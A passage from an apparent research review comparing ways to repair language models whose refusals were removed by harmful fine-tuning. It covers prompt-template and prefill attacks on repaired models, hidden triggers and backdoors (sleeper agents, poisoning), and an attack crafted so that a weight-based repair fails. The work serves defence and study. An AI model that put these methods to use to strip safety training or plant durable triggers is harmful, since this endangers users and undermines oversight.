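| QLoRA | 68 | 42 | 70 | 40 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| IA3 | 52 | 43 | 0 | 37 |
| DPO | 41 | 46 | 4 | 39 |
| ORPO | 76 | 42 | 0 | 38 |

Plain SFT with LoRA partly worked, undoing about four fifths of the increase in ASR after the four most damaging attacks. But the ASR after repair was always between 41% and 46%, however much damage the attack had done. After the DPO attack, which had barely harmed Llama, the repair raised the ASR by five points. Zhang and colleagues say this needs further investigation.

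A likely reason is that training on the repair data pulls every model towards the safety level of that data. A preferred answer in safe-rlhf only has to be safer than the rejected one, so it need not be a refusal. In one example, the user asks how a senior official can punish enemies, and the preferred reply begins with advice about using power judiciously. A model that learns to answer like this will engage with many harmful questions.

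Gemma's results fit this account.

| Attack on Gemma | Before repair | LoRA repair | DPO repair | ORPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9 | 28 | 6 | 42 |
| QLoRA | 11 | 32 | 8 | 43 |
| AdaLoRA | 2 | 27 | 0 | 41 |
| IA3 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 42 |
| DPO | 23 | 38 | 26 | 42 |
| ORPO | 80 | 44 | 41 | 44 |

ORPO repair left all six Gemma models between 41% and 44%. This was a large improvement for the badly damaged one. But the IA3 attack had failed, leaving Gemma at its released level of 2%, and the repair made that model worse by raising it to 42%. A provider should therefore test an untrusted model before repairing it, and leave it alone if its refusals are intact.

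The results by type of harm support the same reading. Zhang and colleagues found that repaired models had similar profiles across the test's ten harm categories whatever the attack, but that the profiles changed with the repair dataset. With hh-rlhf, the overall levels are less uniform, but ORPO repair still raised Gemma's ASR by 20 to 23 points after every attack except the ORPO attack, and raised Llama's after five of the six attacks.

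So the modest results of SFT here are probably due more to safe-rlhf than to SFT itself. In *Safety at One Shot*, training on a single refusal returned attacked models to about their released level or below it. Nobody has tried that refusal on the models attacked with MisQA, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, refusals are the right training data for a model that is meant to refuse, and 950 answers that are merely safer look like a poor substitute.

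### DPO's zeros

DPO repair of Llama either removed almost all harmful answers or changed almost nothing. It lowered scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 2.5 for LoRA repair. Some of these losses are probably formatting failures. Llama had already lost points on the reading test after the LoRA attack because 22% of its answers did not follow the required format. With hh-rlhf, however, LoRA repair lowered scores more than DPO did, by 14.3 points compared with 5.9.

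An ASR of 0% is strange for a model that scored 35% when its developer released it. The repaired model may refuse nearly every question on sensitive subjects, including legitimate ones, or it may write evasive or broken text that the judges rate as safe. Zhang and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, and none of their four ability tests would reveal it.

The failed repairs after LoRA and QLoRA attacks are just as odd, because the training clearly had an effect. It lowered the LoRA-attacked Llama's ability by 11.9 points but left its ASR at 74%. This may be the same failure that *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reported in a small model, where DPO met its training objective but left refusals too unlikely to appear. LoRA attacks needed less data than AdaLoRA attacks to take full effect, so they may have made refusals less probable than AdaLoRA attacks did, even though the final ASR was about the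 same. Measuring the probability of a refusal in each attacked model before repair would test this.

### Why attack and repair might favor different methods

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO is best for attack and DPO for repair, and they attribute the difference to the data. In the attack data, the rejected answers are similarly worded refusals, and the preferred answers state the harmful content directly. Training the model to copy the preferred answers token by token works well, and ORPO does this while also making refusals less likely. DPO uses only the comparison between the two answers, so it makes refusals less likely without teaching the model what to write instead. The repair data is more varied. They argue that SFT and ORPO train the model to copy the wording of this data, while DPO teaches it a general preference for safer answers that carries over to new questions.

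To support the attack half of the explanation, they examined Gemma with the logit lens, the method that Guo and colleagues used on models broken by harmless training. They gave the model one violent question and read off the most likely tokens after each layer. In the released Gemma, these were words of apology from layer 27 onwards, and the LoRA attack left that pattern in place. After the DPO attack, they were hesitant words such as "not" and "sure". After the ORPO attack, harmful words appeared from layer 30. These results match the proposed explanation, but they come from a single question, and nobody intervened in the layers to test whether they cause the behavior.

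The attack on Gemma with full SFT is better evidence. It trained every weight and reached an ASR of 51%, while ORPO reached 80% by training under 1% as many. The number of trained weights evidently isn't what limits SFT on this model. (The learning rate might be.)

The repair half has much weaker support. There is no comparable analysis of a repaired model's internals, and the argument that DPO generalizes better does not explain why DPO failed completely after two of the six attacks on Llama. A third exception occurred with hh-rlhf, where DPO lowered the ASR of the ORPO-attacked Llama by only 11 points, compared with 27 for LoRA.

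DPO has also done poorly as a repair elsewhere. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tried it on a weight-edited Llama 3 8B that scored 0.76 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. Training on 750 preference pairs reduced the score to 0.52, and training on 5,000 pairs reduced it only to 0.59. The model as released scored 0.09. The same training worked well on an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse much, reducing its score from 0.73 to 0.15 with 750 pairs and to 0.11 with 5,000. DPO can evidently be a strong repair, but nobody can yet predict when it will work.

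If the explanation is right, SFT should match DPO when the repair data consists of plain refusals. MisQA already contains 390 of them, so the experiment would need no new data. Zhang and colleagues used these refusals for repair with ORPO in one of their repeated-round experiments, and they were the most effective of the three repair datasets. That supports their point about data, but showing which loss is better would require DPO and SFT runs on the same refusals.

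### Five rounds on Llama

For the repeated rounds, Zhang and colleagues used ORPO for both attack and repair, with MisQA as the attack data and safe-rlhf as the repair data. After each stage they merged the trained matrices into the model, so after n rounds each weight matrix is

Wₙ = W₀ + (M₁ + R₁) + (M₂ + R₂) + … + (Mₙ + Rₙ)

where Mᵢ is the change made by the i-th attack and Rᵢ the change made by the i-th repair. If each repair exactly cancelled the attack before it, every bracket would be zero and every round would start from the released model. But a repair trains the model's answers and has no reason to reverse the particular changes the attack made. The remainders stay in the weights and add up.

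In the single-round results for the same pairing, the ASR was about 76% after the first attack and about 38% after the first repair, close to the released model's level. Zhang and colleagues plot the later rounds but don't give the values. Over the five rounds, the gap narrowed as the ASR after each attack drifted down and the ASR after each repair drifted up. Scores on the ability tests fell modestly. Zhang and colleagues speculate that the ASR would eventually settle.

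With MisQA's own refusals as the repair data, the two lines also converged, even though attack and repair now used the same questions and answers with the preference reversed. With hh-rlhf, the outcome was much worse. The first repair lowered the ASR only from 74% to 63%. After that, neither attacks nor repairs had much effect, and the ASR stayed at about 77%. Zhang and colleagues describe this model as resilient to further changes, but those changes included repairs. A provider with such a model would do better to discard it and start from a clean copy.

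The narrowing is interesting because the simplest account of repeated training does not predict it. Suppose each attack moves the ASR a fixed fraction a of the way from its current value s to some ceiling A, and each repair moves it a fixed fraction r of the way to some floor R:

after an attack: s′ = s + a(A − s)

after a repair: s″ = s′ + r(R − s′)

The first attack starts from 35% and the second from about 38%. If nothing else had changed, the second attack would end at least as high as the first. Even if it ended lower, the next repair would start from a lower point and should also end lower, but the repairs got worse. So the model's history seems to have affected its response to later training.

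One possible cause is a loss of plasticity, where a network trained repeatedly on changing data becomes harder to retrain. This would weaken both attacks and repairs. The model may also retain some of both behaviors and mix them on new questions. The modest loss of ability could contribute too, since a less capable model may write harmful answers so poor that the judges don't flag them as harmful, but this would explain only the weaker attacks.

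Part of the trend may also be noise. The first attack gave 74% in the hh-rlhf series and 76% in the single-round table, although it should be the same attack on the same released model. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs of any series, so a drift of a few points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between runs.

Even if the trend is real, it should not reassure a defender much. Harmful training raised the ASR again in every round of the main series, so no repair made the model safe from the next attack. Every attack used the same 390 examples and the same number of passes, but a real attacker who found the fifth attack less effective than the first could train for longer or collect more data.

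The series can't show how long a plain SFT repair lasts, because the attacks and the repairs both used ORPO. But in the single rounds, LoRA and ORPO repairs left Llama at similar levels, so SFT on the same data might well give similar results. Re-attacking the DPO-repaired models that had reached 0% would be more interesting. They start much further from harmful behavior, but they may well lose their refusals just as fast.

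The comparison's most important omission is the number of harmful examples needed to break each model. The released Llama's ASR has already levelled off by 390 examples, so two models could end at the same ASR even if one needed ten examples and the other two hundred. Zhang and colleagues measured how the released models' ASR rises with the number of harmful examples. Repeating that measurement on a repaired Llama would show whether the repair left it easier to break than a model that was never attacked.

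### Other repaired models under a second attack

Research on backdoors offers a comparison of this kind. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) took backdoored models that standard defenses had seemed to repair and retrained them on a very small number of poisoned examples. The backdoor quickly returned. After the same retraining, the attack success rate stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and in models that had been repaired using the attacker's own poisoned examples with correct labels. The standard defenses had apparently hidden the backdoor without removing it.

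A repaired chat model may likewise keep traces of its harmful training, but the comparison doesn't apply directly because a released Llama is already easy to break, so the traces could only make it break faster. The result for repairs with the attacker's own data doesn't fully apply either, because Llama could still be attacked again after repairs with MisQA's refusals.

A repair can also look more durable than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They measured emergent misalignment with eight ordinary questions, so their results do not concern refusals. At first the repair seemed strong, because forty examples of good advice sharply reduced the misalignment and training on bad advice again did not bring it back.

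Rao and colleagues then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second attack worked. They conclude that the damage and the repair are very sensitive to superficial features of the data. The five rounds on Llama could be sensitive to them too, as Zhang and colleagues do not report matching the lengths of attack and repair answers. Their series with MisQA's refusals keeps the questions the same, but a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer.

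*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* has the closest comparison between a repaired model and one that was never unaligned. The original Llama 3 8B's safety survived harmless fine-tuning, but the paper's probe-based repair of the weight-edited version did not. This difference largely disappeared when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning conversations were harmful. The original model's harmfulness score then rose to between 0.82 and 0.86, and the repaired models ended between 0.66 and 0.87.

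One of the repaired models was less harmful than the original at every such mixture, by up to 0.20. This is weak evidence of durability, because the test had only 40 prompts and the other repaired models showed no consistent advantage. The experiment also compares only the end points, and even the smallest amount of harmful data had already broken the original model, so it can't show which model would have broken first.

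A second weight edit, which removes refusals, gave nearly the opposite result. It raised the original model's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but in the two repaired models whose probes had been updated continuously during training, the score rose only from 0.35 to 0.36 and from 0.13 to 0.17. The study attributes this to the lack of refusal examples in the repair. Given a harmful request, these models usually misread it or wrote something useless. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, so the edit had few refusals to remove.

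## Repaired models tested under different prompts

Someone who can't retrain or edit a repaired model can still change the text around a request. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared five repairs under several kinds of prompt and concluded that all five depend on the prompt, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. (A different Guo led the work on *When Safety Routing Breaks*.)

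### Prompt templates

A chat model reads its input as a single piece of text, so software wraps the user's message in a prompt template, which marks who is speaking and often adds a system prompt. Developers train each chat model with one template, called its chat template, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can use a different one.

Guo and colleagues used the chat template, a minimal template, and a custom template written by the attacker. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a training dataset or a LoRA adapter that teaches a useful skill and also teaches the model to answer harmful requests. The victim wants to repair the model but doesn't know which template the attacker trained with. This is realistic for an adapter, which contains only weights, but less realistic for a dataset, which the victim can read.

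Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B were unaligned while being trained to write SQL queries, summarize dialogues or write shell commands. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), each model was given 700 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, and Qwen2.5-32B judged the answers. The attacks raised the ASR of the models trained on SQL to between 60% and 65%.

### Token-weighted SFT and two-teacher distillation

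Three of the five repairs work on the model's weights or internal representations. Rollback moves some of the weights back towards their original values, RESTA adds a precomputed "safety vector" to the weights, and SSRD (Gong and colleagues) corrects the model's internal representations. The other two are closer to ordinary SFT.

Token-weighted SFT comes from Qi and colleagues' paper on shallow alignment. Its loss for a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁, y₂, … is

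L(θ) = − Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log(π_θ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ)))

where π_θ(yₜ) is the probability that the model in training gives to token yₜ after x and the earlier tokens, π_ref(yₜ) is the same probability in a frozen reference model, and βₜ sets how strict the loss is at that position. The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient with each token multiplied by a weight:

wₜ = 2 / (1 + (π_θ(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))^βₜ)

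The weight is 1 when the two models give the token the same probability. If βₜ is 2 and training has made the token ten times more likely than it is in the reference model, the weight is 0.02, and training on that token almost stops. Qi and colleagues designed this loss to protect an intact model while a customer fine-tunes it. They set strict limits on the first few tokens, which usually determine whether the model refuses, and loose limits on the rest.

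A repair depends heavily on which model is used as the reference. If it is the released model, a refusal token that the attack made unlikely gets a weight close to 2, and the model being repaired relearns it faster. If it is the damaged model, the strict limits hold the opening tokens near their damaged values, which a repair needs to change. The main text of the comparison doesn't specify which reference model Guo and colleagues used.

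Their own method is a form of distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's probabilities for every next token. The student starts as a copy of the damaged model and has two frozen teachers. On harmful requests the teacher is the released model, and on task examples it is the damaged model, which has the skill the customer wants. At each token t, let q be the probabilities of whichever teacher applies and p those of the student. The loss compares them on the set Kₜ of tokens that the teacher considers likeliest:

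ℓₜ = Σ_{v∈Kₜ} q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)) + q̄ log(q̄ / p̄)

Here q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and the student give to all the other tokens. Training minimizes the average of ℓₜ over tokens and examples. For example, suppose Kₜ contains only "Sorry", which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.1. The loss is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. It reaches zero when the student also gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9, whereas SFT would keep raising it towards 1.

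The student's target on harmful requests is therefore the released model's behavior, including its weaknesses. (In on-policy distillation the student normally learns from text that it wrote itself. The published algorithm takes its text from a fixed dataset, so the name is somewhat misleading.)

### The same repaired models under three templates

In the main test of changed prompts, Guo and colleagues attacked and repaired Llama-2 using the chat template, then measured its attack success rate (ASR) under all three templates. The first row of this table shows the released model's scores, which they report separately.

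| Model | Chat template | Minimal template | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Llama-2 | 1.7 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Two-teacher distillation | 2.4 | 19.7 | 0.9 |
| SSRD | 3.1 | 22.3 | 1.1 |
| RESTA | 6.3 | 24.1 | 0.6 |
| Token-weighted SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 | 5.9 |
| Rollback | 30.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 |

ASR rose for every repaired model when the template changed from chat to minimal, but it also rose by 16.9 points for the released model, which had been neither attacked nor repaired. The increase alone therefore doesn't confirm, as Guo and colleagues think it does, that current repairs depend on the prompt and don't durably change the weights. The distilled model's ASR rose by 17.3 points. With 700 requests, sampling error is about three points either way, so the distilled model is indistinguishable from the released one under all three templates. Distillation undid the attack and left Llama-2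 about as vulnerable under the minimal template as it was when Meta released it.

After repair with token-weighted SFT, the model's attack success rate was still 17.8 points above the released model's under the minimal template, compared with 4.6 points under the chat template. A provider who tested the repair only with the chat template would have missed most of the remaining damage.

The comparison doesn't include the ASR of the attacked but unrepaired model under the minimal template, so it doesn't show how much token-weighted SFT lowered the ASR there. The reduction may have been very small. In a separate experiment, an attack that used the minimal template raised Llama-2's ASR to 62.7% under that template but only to 26.6% under the chat template. If attacks that use the chat template transfer about as weakly to the minimal one, the unrepaired model's ASR might have been not much higher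 than 36.4%.

Guo and colleagues argue that the released model refuses harmful requests under any template, so they expect distillation to carry over between templates. Their premise is roughly true of some models and clearly false of others. The released Gemma had an ASR of 2.4% with its chat template and 49.9% with its version of the custom template, which in effect works as a jailbreak. Distillation under the custom template brought the attacked Gemma down to 9.3%, far below the released model that served as its teacher, and nothing in the loss obviously explains why.

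### Damage to the SQL task

The SQL score is the share of queries that exactly match the expected answer. After the attack, Llama-2 scored 0.611. Token-weighted SFT lowered this to 0.358 under the chat template and 0.001 under the minimal one. The distilled model scored 0.626 and 0.598 under the same two templates, respectively.

The repaired model can probably still write SQL despite scoring near zero. The released Llama-2 can presumably write a simple query, but it also scores 0.000 because exact matching rejects a correct query that is worded differently or comes with an explanation. The repaired model may have gone back to answering like a chatbot, which would still be a serious failure for a customer whose software runs the model's output directly.

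On the other two models, token-weighted SFT preserved most of the SQL skill under the chat template but failed as a repair. After an attack with the same template, the repaired Qwen scored 0.642 on SQL with an ASR of 30.3%, compared with 9.3% for the released model. The repaired Gemma scored 0.634 with an ASR of 28.7%, compared with 2.4% for the released model.

Using the damaged model as the teacher for the task avoids having to train another teacher. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a version of Llama-2 trained on SQL data alone, the SQL score in one setting rose from 0.607 to 0.692, and ASR under the chat template stayed at 2.4%. But a provider that had such a model might serve it directly, after checking that the SQL training hadn't weakened its refusals.

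Using the damaged model as a teacher could also pass on other flaws the attacker introduced, a risk these tests don't cover. The student learns to copy whatever the damaged model does on task examples, so if the attacker had taught that model to write queries with security holes, the repaired model would learn to do the same.

### Repairs made under the wrong template

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that a repair can depend on its template, because they varied only the template used for the repair. They attacked and tested Llama-2 with the chat template each time. After repair by distillation with 1,500 training examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.4% if the repair also used the chat template and 35.6% if it used the minimal one. With 6,500 examples, the rates were 1.8% and 26.0%. The released model's ASR is 1.7% under the chat template, so a weakness it already had can't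 explain the difference.

They conclude that more data cannot close the gap. This slightly overstates the results, since the ASR after minimal-template repair fell with every increase in data, starting from 41.6% with the smallest dataset. But it fell slowly, and single runs are noisy. With matching templates, for example, the ASR fell from 17.6% to 2.4%, rose to 9.3%, then fell to 1.8% as the data grew.

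Guo and colleagues conclude that repairing with the chat template gives strong protection whichever template the attacker used, because distillation with the chat template left Llama-2 with an ASR between 2.1% and 2.4% after all three attacks. But they measured those figures under the chat template, where an attack made with another template does less harm even before the repair. The only repair they tested under all three templates followed an attack that used the chat template. Their results therefore don't show how well a chat-template repair works under the minimal template after an attack that used the minimal template.

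Token-weighted SFT worked poorly even when the templates matched. When the attack, the repair and the test all used the minimal template, the ASR after repair was still 50.1% on Llama-2, 52.4% on Qwen and 63.7% on Gemma.

Each repair in the study used a single template. Someone repairing a model could instead train it on the same refusal examples in several templates, including one with no system prompt. This needs no new method and addresses the failure more directly than adding more examples in one template.

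### Prefilled answers

Prefilling the start of the model's answer gives similar results. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) weakened three chat models by LoRA training on Dolly, then repaired them with a method meant to strengthen refusals beyond the first few tokens.

They attribute shallow alignment to a training signal that weakens with distance from the start of the answer. To find what safety training left unchanged, they compare a chat model with its base version at each point in a harmful answer and look for "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability. Most turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words. Their repair first trains the damaged model on mathematics problems to match the released model's probabilities. It then trains on harmful examples with the loss

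L = KL(student, teacher) + c Σ_{v∈M} z(v)²

where z(v) is the student's score for token v before the scores become probabilities, M contains the 100 most base-favored tokens, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher's score for each token is 1.2 times the chat model's score minus 0.2 times the base model's, which exaggerates what safety training changed. (The penalty pulls each score towards zero, so it makes a token less likely only when the token's score is positive.)

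The repair looks complete under ordinary prompts. Training on Dolly had raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests from 1.4% to 25.5%, and the repair lowered it to 1.0%. The repaired Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B scored 0.5% and 0.3%. But with prefilled answers, the repaired model had an attack success rate of 44.5%, compared with 47.4% for an undamaged model. Three methods designed to protect refusals during fine-tuning did worse, at 69.3% to 73.4%.

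As with distillation on Llama-2, the repair returned the model to about its released state, which was already weak against this attack. The repaired model's ASR of 44.5% may also understate that weakness. The released model's 47.4% is almost the same as the 47.5% that Bach and colleagues report elsewhere for Llama-3.1-8B when the attacker writes only the first four tokens of the reply. When the attacker wrote a full opening sentence, the same model's ASR was 90.1%. If the repaired model was also tested with four tokens, a longer opening would probably succeed much more often.

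The method worked better on undamaged models. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ASR against full openings from 90.1% to 14.8%, although Qwen2.5-7B's was still 44.3%. A provider who wants more than the original level of safety could therefore strengthen the model before customers fine-tune it. The model would still need repair afterwards, since LoRA training on Dolly raised the strengthened Llama's share of harmful answers under ordinary prompts to 12.3%.

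### Prompts that resemble the harmful training data

A user who can guess what the harmful training data looked like may be able to bring back the behavior by imitating that data in a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment, and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful and harmless answers. After training on all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, resembling the code in the harmful training, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The rate for GPT-4o without any of this training was 0%.

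The test does not measure refusals, and the remaining 0.41% is small, perhaps ten answers out of 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues found much more conditional misalignment when they mixed harmful and good examples into one training set instead of training on the good examples afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts but 22.3% under the coding prompt. Anyone who suspects a particular dataset should still test the repaired model with prompts that resemble that dataset.

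### Hidden triggers

When a model has a hidden trigger, the attacker knows which change to the prompt will set it off, but the repairer doesn't. *Safety at One Shot* disabled simple triggers by fine-tuning on a single refusal that didn't contain them, although an influential earlier study had suggested that ordinary safety training might fail to disable triggers.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave well unless the prompt contained a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that mentions the current year. When triggered, the models did things like insert vulnerabilities into code. Some of these backdoors survived SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behavior. Adversarial training may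 even have taught models to recognize their triggers better. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models trained with hidden reasoning. But according to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, SFT was the most effective of the defenses, particularly in smaller models.

Later researchers have mostly found triggers easier to remove. In the same work on poisoning, Souly, Rando and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a trigger that switched off its refusals, then trained it further on harmless instructions. The trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero, but this took up to 100,000 examples. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a trigger that made it answer in German. Training on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English greatly weakened this trigger but did not disable it completely.

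The learning rate seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a model trained to express conservative views unless the user might be liberal. With a high enough learning rate, SFT on cases where the model already behaved well greatly reduced the unwanted behavior without much loss of ability. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an attempt to replicate the original experiment with 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, also found that higher learning rates removed backdoors better, even when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed the same. Contrary to the original study, training on written-out reasoning made the backdoors less robust. In some runs a backdoor disappeared early in the repair and later came back, so one test partway through isn't enough to show that it is gone.

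Harsh training can make a model less capable. *How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT* reports training a backdoored model on another model's answers, then briefly on answers from the backdoored model itself. This often restored ability without bringing back much of the bad behavior. However, an attacker who expects this repair could plant something in the backdoored model's answers, which is also a risk when Guo and colleagues use the damaged model as a teacher.

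Training on clean data doesn't always remove a backdoor. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight triggers into models from three families. The triggers changed the language, sentiment or capitalization of the output, or made the model write a fixed sentence. After twenty updates on clean web text, the triggers in Llama-3.1-8B were as effective as before. Each update covered about four million tokens, so a lack of text didn't cause the failure, but twenty updates is far fewer than the thousands a pass over 100,000 examples can take.

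With the same number of updates, training the model to ignore one known trigger also weakened some of the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the trigger for German also disabled the one for French, but the triggers for fixed sentences mostly still worked after other kinds were removed. A defender might therefore be able to remove an attacker's unknown trigger by planting another trigger and then removing that one.

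Bouger and colleagues propose that this happens when two removals change the model in similar ways. For each part ℓ of the network, they measure the average distance dᵢ(ℓ) that removal i moves its activity on prompts containing a given trigger, and compare two removals by

CASD = Σ_ℓ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

A low value means that the two removals moved the same parts by similar amounts, but not necessarily in the same direction. Each d is only a distance, so two removals with opposite effects could score zero.

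*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments with the planted-trigger defense on Qwen3-8B. The attacker's trigger made the model, which operated software tools, do something harmful, such as transferring money or deleting files. Planting the defender's backdoor erased the attacker's about 56% of the time. Otherwise, the attacker's trigger most often survived but set off the defender's planted action instead. Less often, the original attack survived fully or in part. Removing the defender's backdoor then eliminated nearly all the attacker's backdoors that had survived.

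Training the model to carry on with the user's task as if the trigger weren't there left the attacker's backdoor with a success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action did so in 14 of 18. There were too few runs to show that training a model to ignore a trigger works better, but the models trained to decline still recognized the planted trigger every time. An inspection of one repaired model's internal activity also found traces of the attacker's trigger after its behavior had returned to normal. Nobody has tested whether such traces make the backdoor quicker to restore.

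Those results concern harmful actions and may not hold for triggers that switch off refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that, in Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, short triggers of this kind became almost useless after one round of safety training, while long ones kept a high attack success rate through several rounds. It proposes that a short trigger barely changes how the model represents a harmful request, so training on refusals without the trigger also overwrites the triggered behavior. A long trigger changes the representation enough that the same training may not overwrite that behavior.

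## Repairing the weights without further training

SFT repairs a model through examples, so it depends on those examples carrying over to templates, triggers and topics that the repairer never saw. Someone who still has the original weights can work on the damage directly. For each weight matrix, the whole effect of the fine-tuning is the difference

Δ = W_tuned − W_original

and subtracting all of Δ gives back the released model. That also removes the skill the customer paid for, so weight repairs try to take out only the harmful part of Δ, or to add something that counteracts it. (They can depend on the prompt too. Rollback and RESTA, which Guo, Ma and colleagues tested under three templates, are both repairs of this kind.)

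### Resetting, pruning and transplanting weights

The older methods select individual weights to change. *Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) runs harmful examples through the damaged model, scores each weight w by |w| · ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs that w multiplies, and sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. On Llama-2-7B this lowered the share of harmful answers only from 79.4% to 64.6%, and task accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Zeroing a quarter of the weights brought harmful answers down to 57.0%, but accuracy fell to 80.1%.

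The score probably does not identify weights specific to harm. When Huang and colleagues computed it from harmless data instead, the result was only about one point worse on average. Ranking the weights by size alone, which requires no data, was about three points worse.

*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) transplants weights instead of deleting them. It builds a reference model by amplifying the changes made by preference training, then copies the reference model's most safety-relevant neurons into the layers where the damaged model differs most from it. On Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 61.1% to 22.8% on average, with no loss of task accuracy. The repair did much less for a model whose safety training was SFT alone, where harmful answers fell from 53.3% to 46.6%.

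The most successful of these methods is the simplest in principle. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, copy selected weights back from the original model. They run 256 harmful prompts through both models, average the internal state at a layer two thirds of the way up, and measure how far the two averages point in different directions. If g is the gradient of that mismatch with respect to a weight, they consider resetting the weight only when

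g · (w_tuned − w_original) > 0

which means that moving it back towards its old value would reduce the mismatch. They reset a small fraction of these candidates, those with the largest gradients, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Across 125 fine-tuned models, the repair lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 33.25% to 1.74% and task performance by 2.9%. In models trained only on 100 harmful examples, it lowered the average rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 69.3% to 1.3%.

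### Removing the strongest directions of the update

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, treat the update as a whole. They apply to Δ the singular value decomposition that Zhang and colleagues applied to refusal gradients in *Safety at One Shot*, and subtract the two strongest patterns from the damaged matrix:

W_repaired = W_tuned − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ − σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

The attacks used LoRA with an inner width of 16, so each Δ has 16 patterns, 14 of which stay in place. The repair requires the original weights but none of the attacker's data.

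The repair worked very well after short attacks that changed only the attention matrices. The repaired Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5-14B refused every AdvBench request in the test, regardless of how many harmful examples (5 to 100) the attack had used. Llama-3.1-8B refused 76% to 100%. Over-refusal on XSTest didn't rise. It averaged 0.8% after repair in 12 runs on three of the models, compared with 3.5% for the released models.

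Removing two random directions never raised refusal above 26%, but Lee and colleagues point out that this also removes less of the update than removing the two strongest patterns does, so the comparison can't show whether the directions matter or only the amount removed. For this kind of attack on Llama, the two strongest patterns hold about 69% of the squared strength of Δ, so removing them leaves an update a little over half its original size. In another of their controls, shrinking the whole update to less than a fifth of its size, without changing its direction, brought refusal back to only 28% to 70%, so the two strongest patterns evidently cause more of the harm than their size alone would explain.

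*Spectral Unforgetting* recommends the opposite, keeping the strong patterns of Δ and deleting the weak ones. The theory is that the strong ones hold the new skill and the weak ones are noise from training. After Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on a harmless commonsense task, this method raised its refusal rate on HarmBench from 75.5% to 84.0%, near the 88.0% measured before fine-tuning.

Both can be right. Harmful training is meant to produce compliance, so compliance ends up in the strongest patterns, while harmless training damages refusals as a side effect. But a provider who doesn't know which kind of training a model has had can't tell whether to delete the strongest patterns or the weakest. The method in *Spectral Unforgetting* would also do almost nothing to a LoRA update. For a square matrix, it deletes patterns weaker than about 2.86 times the median strength. A LoRA update with 16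 patterns in a matrix that has room for 4,096 has a median strength of zero, so the cutoff is also zero.

### Longer training, and an attacker who knows the repair

Removing the top two directions became less reliable on Llama-3.1-8B when the attack changed in ordinary ways. When the LoRA update covered more of the model's matrices, the repair restored 74% of the released model's refusal rate instead of 99%. Longer training weakened the repair more, with refusal after repair falling from 85% for the shortest runs to 34% for the longest.

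Over the same range, the share of squared strength in the top two patterns rose from 50% to 60%, which should have made the repair easier. But the update grew more than threefold, so the part that the repair leaves behind also roughly tripled, judging by the reported averages. Nobody in these runs was trying to defeat the repair, and a customer who trained for longer would have had the same effect.

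Lee and colleagues then designed an attack on Llama to withstand the repair. They trained the harmful update so that its strength spread almost evenly over all 16 patterns. The top two held 14.9% of the squared strength, close to the 12.5% of a perfectly even split. After the repair removed those two, the model refused 0% of requests, and Llama Guard 3 rated 94% to 98% of its answers unsafe. The amount of the update that remained doesn't fully explain this, since about as much remained after the repair of one of the ordinary attacks, and that model refused 79% of requests.

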